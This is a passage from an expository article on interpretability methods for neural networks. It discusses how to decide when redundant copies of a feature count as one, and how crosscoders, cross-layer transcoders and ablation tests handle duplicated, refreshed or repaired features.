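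All three rules leave out the counterweight, because the output is higher without it. If a sufficient set had to match the intact output, rather than reach at least that level, the only sufficient set in the small network would include the counterweight. Matching is a less reliable test in a real model, where the effects of omitting different components can cancel out, as they did in Wang and colleagues' naive circuit.

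The experimenter could exclude the dormant backup by borrowing from Halpern's definition and holding every kept part at its intact value. The backup's intact value is zero, so keeping it produces nothing, while a live copy kept at 1 still produces the output. But the test would then keep only the last link of every chain. Suppose $a$ feeds a relay $c$, and $c$ alone writes the output. The minimal sufficient set contains both if $c$ must compute its value from $a$, but if the experimenter holds $c$ at its intact value, $c$ is sufficient alone and $a$ drops out, although the whole output came from $a$. To recover $a$, the experimenter would have to repeat the test with $c$ as the output.

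## Counting a feature that is computed in several places

The tests of necessity and sufficiency both start from a list of variables. In the small network with two live copies, $a$ and $b$ are separate entries on that list, and the ablation criterion rejects each of them. One could also treat them as a single feature held in two places. Ablating $a$ then removes only part of the feature, so the null result is not evidence against the feature. A trained network has no such list, so the researcher has to decide when two variables are the same feature.

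### Four rules and four cases

Researchers use at least four rules for this, often without stating them. Two variables might count as one feature if:

- they carry the same information, meaning that they take high values on the same inputs
- the network writes them along the same direction
- the same later components read them
- they are interchangeable in effect, meaning that removing either one changes the output in the same way

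Suppose a network has a variable that equals 1 if a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and its output depends on this variable. The network could produce the variable in more than one place in several ways:

1. Two heads in the same layer each add 1 along a direction $d$. A later neuron signals French if it receives at least 1 along $d$.
2. One head adds 1 along $d$ and the other adds 1 along a perpendicular direction $e$. One later neuron reads $d$, another reads $e$, and either neuron is enough for the output.
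3. Layer 2 adds 1 along $d$. Layers 5 and 8 refresh the value, each adding half of the amount already there, so the total goes from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. The output is proportional to the total.
4. Layer 2 adds 1 along $d$. Layer 3 uses the value for some other purpose and subtracts it. Layer 8 works out the language again from the text and adds 1 along $d$, which the output needs.

The table gives the number of features that each rule finds among the places that add the French signal.

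| Case | Same information | Same direction | Same later readers | Interchangeable in effect | Ablating one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads, one direction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no change for either head |
| Two heads, two directions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | no change for either head |
| One write, two refreshes | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | lose everything at layer 2, a third at layer 5 or 8 |
| Deletion and recomputation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | no change at layer 2, lose everything at layer 8 |

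The rules agree only when two heads write the same direction $d$. The residual stream holds the sum of what they add, so no later component receives the two contributions separately, and the two heads compute one feature. Ablating either head leaves 1 along $d$, which is still enough, while removing $d$ from the stream after both heads removes the feature.

When a network stores the same information in two directions, ablating one of them has no effect. Under the information rule, that ablation removed half of one feature. Under the direction rule, there are two features, and neither is necessary. When later layers refresh a feature, the losses from ablating each layer separately add up to 167% of the output, because layers 5 and 8 amplify what layer 2 wrote. Ablating only layer 8 would lead an experimenter to underrate the feature, and ablating only layer 2 would not show that most of the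 final signal comes from later layers. When the network deletes a feature and recomputes it, an ablation at layer 2 suggests that the network ignores the language of the text, while an ablation at layer 8 suggests that the network uses it.

The information rule finds one feature in every case, but it also merges things that are not copies. Layer 3 subtracts the value on exactly the inputs where it is present, so the rule would treat the subtraction as another copy of the signal. It would also merge a signal with any component that always responds to that signal by opposing it.

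Interchangeability in effect has a different weakness. In the first two cases the effects match only because both are zero, and an idle variable would match too. Two required steps can also have matching effects while carrying different information. Suppose $y = a \times b$, where $a$ is 1 if the text is in French and $b$ is 1 if the user has asked for a translation. Removing either one sets $y$ to zero on every input, so their effects are identical. But on a French text with no request for a translation, using $a$ in place of $b$ raises $y$ from 0 to 1.

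### When two features have the same effect

The direction rule and the effect rule can give different results in trained networks too. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared them in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li trained several sparse autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting values and paired each feature with one in another autoencoder so that their directions matched as closely as possible. Li then removed each member of a pair and compared the two changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change.

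Depending on the network, the layer and the number of features, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, or when Li shuffled the pairs. Two features can point the same way and still respond to different parts of an image, so removing them has different effects. Li captures this with an error that compares what the two features add at the layer itself:

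$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the features' activations across the image, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. The error is zero when all three equal 1. If the directions and strengths match exactly but $\rho$ is 0.5, the error is 1, the same as if the second feature did nothing. The formula combines the direction rule with the information rule. On the first set of test images, a cutoff of 0.25 on this error mispredicted the result at the output for at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting, although Li added this analysis after scoring the main comparisons.

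Li compared two descriptions of one layer, not two places in a network. Features in different layers feed different downstream components, and the formula has no term for that. Li also excluded features whose removal had almost no effect on the output, which would exclude fully redundant features. To apply the test to copies of a feature, an experimenter would have to measure each copy's effect with the others removed.

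### Which rule a dictionary applies

Most lists of features, called dictionaries, come from sparse autoencoders, and the way the autoencoder is trained determines which copies of a feature the dictionary merges. An autoencoder trained on one layer describes that layer with as few active directions as it can. If two heads always write $d$ and $e$ together, a single entry along $d+e$ describes both with one active direction instead of two, so the dictionary will probably merge them. But if each layer has its own dictionary, a value that stays in the residual stream for five layers gets five entries.

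Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed a tool that merges such entries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, train one dictionary on many layers at once. A crosscoder computes a single set of feature values from all of the layers,

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\,a^l(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big),$$

where $a^l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$, and then reconstructs each layer from those values with its own matrix $W^l_{\text{dec}}$. Each feature therefore has one value on a given input but may have a different direction in every layer. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Zeyu Yun and others, which required a feature to keep the same direction. A crosscoder follows the information rule instead. In their hypothetical example, two features combine into a third over a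 few layers. Separate dictionaries would list 13 features, and an ideal crosscoder would list three.

Their measurements of real duplication are indirect. In an 18-layer model, they compared one crosscoder with 18 separate autoencoders that had the same total number of features. The crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, which counts both reconstruction error and the number and size of active features. They infer that the layers share a good deal of redundant structure. But at large training budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss, and the difference in loss does not measure what share of the features are duplicates. Grouping the autoencoders' features after training could in principle measure that share, but they expect the randomness of training to make this difficult.

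The crosscoder also showed that the direction rule would split many features. Feature directions were far more stable across layers than chance would predict, but most still drifted substantially, even in layers where the feature was strong. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that MLP layers often pass a feature on along a different direction. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually on either side. Several layers may compute the feature jointly, or one layer may write it and the next amplify it. The crosscoder gives a single entry in either case, so telling them apart would need further experiments. Lindsey and colleagues describe all of these findings as preliminary.

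The same feature value can also be used in different ways. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the directions had very low or negative correlation. They suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Under the information rule each of these is one feature, but under the reader rule some may be two.

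### Folding a chain into one feature

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which describes what the MLP layers compute instead of what the residual stream contains. Each feature reads the stream at one layer $\ell'$ and contributes to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones:

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

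where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the values of the features that read at layer $\ell'$ and $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ is the reconstructed output of MLP layer $\ell$.

A cross-layer transcoder suits a value that later layers refresh. In many models the residual stream grows rapidly from layer to layer, and normalization then shrinks the relative size of whatever earlier layers wrote, so the model has to amplify old information repeatedly to keep it readable. Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with separate transcoders for each layer, using 10 million features in both cases. The average path from the input to the predicted token had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, and the cross-layer transcoder combined them into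 features in layer 1. Combining the copies also removes the need to decide how to share credit between them.

But the folded graph may leave out something the model does. In the separate transcoders, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforce each other through later layers. The cross-layer version shows none of this. If the model itself works this way, the folded description is unfaithful to it, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, which describes a one-week project, shows that the problem can be more general. In a toy model with a known circuit, cross-layer transcoders gave the right output but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, so the intermediate steps disappeared. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The evidence from real language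 models is preliminary. A folded feature may therefore combine a calculation with its result, as well as several copies of one value.

Accuracy may not be enough to decide which description is better. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced MLP layers in an image model with each kind of transcoder. The two performed very similarly, although only the cross-layer kind shows how one layer contributes to another.

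Deletion is a problem for both approaches. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the outputs of neighbouring layers cancel because layers write candidate features and the following layers delete some of them. A dictionary trained on a single layer would list the deleted candidates alongside the features that persist. The researchers argue that cross-layer transcoders have an advantage because they span both layers. A feature that writes a vector in one layer and its negative in the next would then appear as one entry with little net contribution. This evidence concerns only deletion and does not show that a later layer recomputes the deleted value.

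Researchers also change the rule to suit the question. Ameisen and colleagues often merge features by hand into groups called supernodes. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three separate features respond to different uses of the word "Digital". All three matter because the word begins with D, so the researchers merge them into one supernode. Depending on the claim they want to make, they group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar connections. They tried to automate the grouping, but no single method covered all the cases they needed.

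### Ablating a feature at every layer

If a feature can appear in many layers, ablating it means removing it from all of them. Ameisen and colleagues warn that subtracting the feature's usual contribution at each layer as the network runs may count the same effect twice. In the French example with refreshes, layers 2, 5 and 8 add 1, 0.5 and 0.75. Once the experimenter removes the 1, layer 5 has nothing to amplify and adds 0. Subtracting its usual 0.5 anyway brings the total to −0.5. Layer 8 then adds −0.25, and subtracting its usual 0.75 brings the total to −1.5, which reverses the signal instead of deleting it.

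Constrained patching avoids this by computing the altered MLP outputs in advance. For every layer in a chosen range, it subtracts the feature's contribution from the intact output and holds the layer's output at the result. The three additions in the example become 0, and so does their total. Only layers after the range can respond to the removal.

The result therefore depends on where the range ends. In the case of deletion and recomputation, if the range ends at layer 3, layer 8 can still produce the value again. If the range extends to layer 8, it removes the value there too, but it also overwrites any response in the layers between. If the range covers the whole network, every MLP layer has a fixed output and the test no longer shows how the network responds. Ameisen and colleagues accept that this makes it hard to measure a feature's entire effect.

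Other copies can survive even when the range is well chosen. One reason is that the dictionary may have split one role into several features. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve, so removing one "say 'during'" feature leaves others in place. The dictionary also misses some information. Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model left a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the one for Haiku left 21.7%. The dictionary leaves out attention heads too, and the experiments held attention patterns fixed, so heads could not repair the computation by changing what they attend to, as several backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

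The dictionary also includes features that were inactive in the intact run, but the graphs normally show only active ones, so a backup that switches on after an ablation would be missing. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from becoming active. This would be a way to look for dormant backups among features instead of heads.

Removing a single feature often seems to be too weak an intervention. To change the model's output noticeably, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values instead of zero. In the "DAG" example, reversing the one feature that promotes an A as the second letter had little effect, so they had to use −5 times its value. They suspect their features capture the model's mechanisms only partly. Cancellation by the next layer could also contribute, as Patrawala and colleagues argue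 for steering experiments in general.

Removing a group of features can have a much larger effect than removing one. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) removed nine features together from the last position of prompts in which a model has to infer a task from examples. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The nine clearly matter as a group, but this result alone does not show whether they are copies of one another or steps in one calculation.

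### Roles that move between heads

The same question arises when we compare a network at different points in its training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined Pythia models at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. The attention heads that did a particular job changed, but performance generally did not fall.

In the model with 160 million parameters, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, 5.9, which predicts the next item in a sequence such as days or numbers, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, while head 11.0 began to show more of it. Head 11.0 is in the last layer, so no later layer can read its output, as later layers could with 5.9. By the reader rule, the two heads do not carry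 the same feature, although they do the same job.

Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm for the Mary and John task stayed the same. For each step, they calculated how much of the possible ablation effect came from the heads with the expected role. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. After the circuit had formed, the shares stayed stable even when individual heads changed roles.

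This favours counting by role. A researcher who identified the feature with head 4.6 would conclude that the model had lost it, even though the step that copies the right name was still there. Gong and colleagues make a related argument about ablation, that an explanation of a self-repairing model must describe how responsibility shifts when a circuit fails.

The support is limited, however, because at each checkpoint Tigges and colleagues selected heads that scored highly on a test for a given role and whose ablation hurt performance. The result therefore shows only that some heads continued to fill each role, not that they passed on the same information along the same direction. They suggest that self-repair may explain the stable performance, but they did not test this. Testing it would require ablating the old and new heads separately and together around the time of the handover, as Rivière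 and Trott did for their pair of heads in a smaller model.

### Whether networks repair features

McGrath and colleagues left open whether repair also happens with features, and the question appears to be still unanswered. A direct test would remove a component that writes a feature, then measure the feature's value in every later layer, as well as the logit. If only the logit recovers, the network has not repaired the feature. If the feature's value also recovers, the experimenter would still need to check that other components use it.

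The closest evidence comes from a validation test by Ameisen and colleagues, who considered whether inactive parts of the network might correct for an ablation and dampen its effect. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph over a range of three layers and measured the change in later features. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predicted influence, and few pairs of features had a large predicted influence but no measured effect. This suggests that full repair is uncommon among the features in these graphs.

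The rank correlation doesn't rule out partial repair, because it would not change if later layers restored the same share of every removal. With attention patterns fixed, agreement on direct interactions between features is also nearly guaranteed, so only the indirect effects are a real check. In a separate test, predictions became much worse many layers after an intervention. Repair could be part of the reason, but errors in the replacement model also build up from layer to layer.
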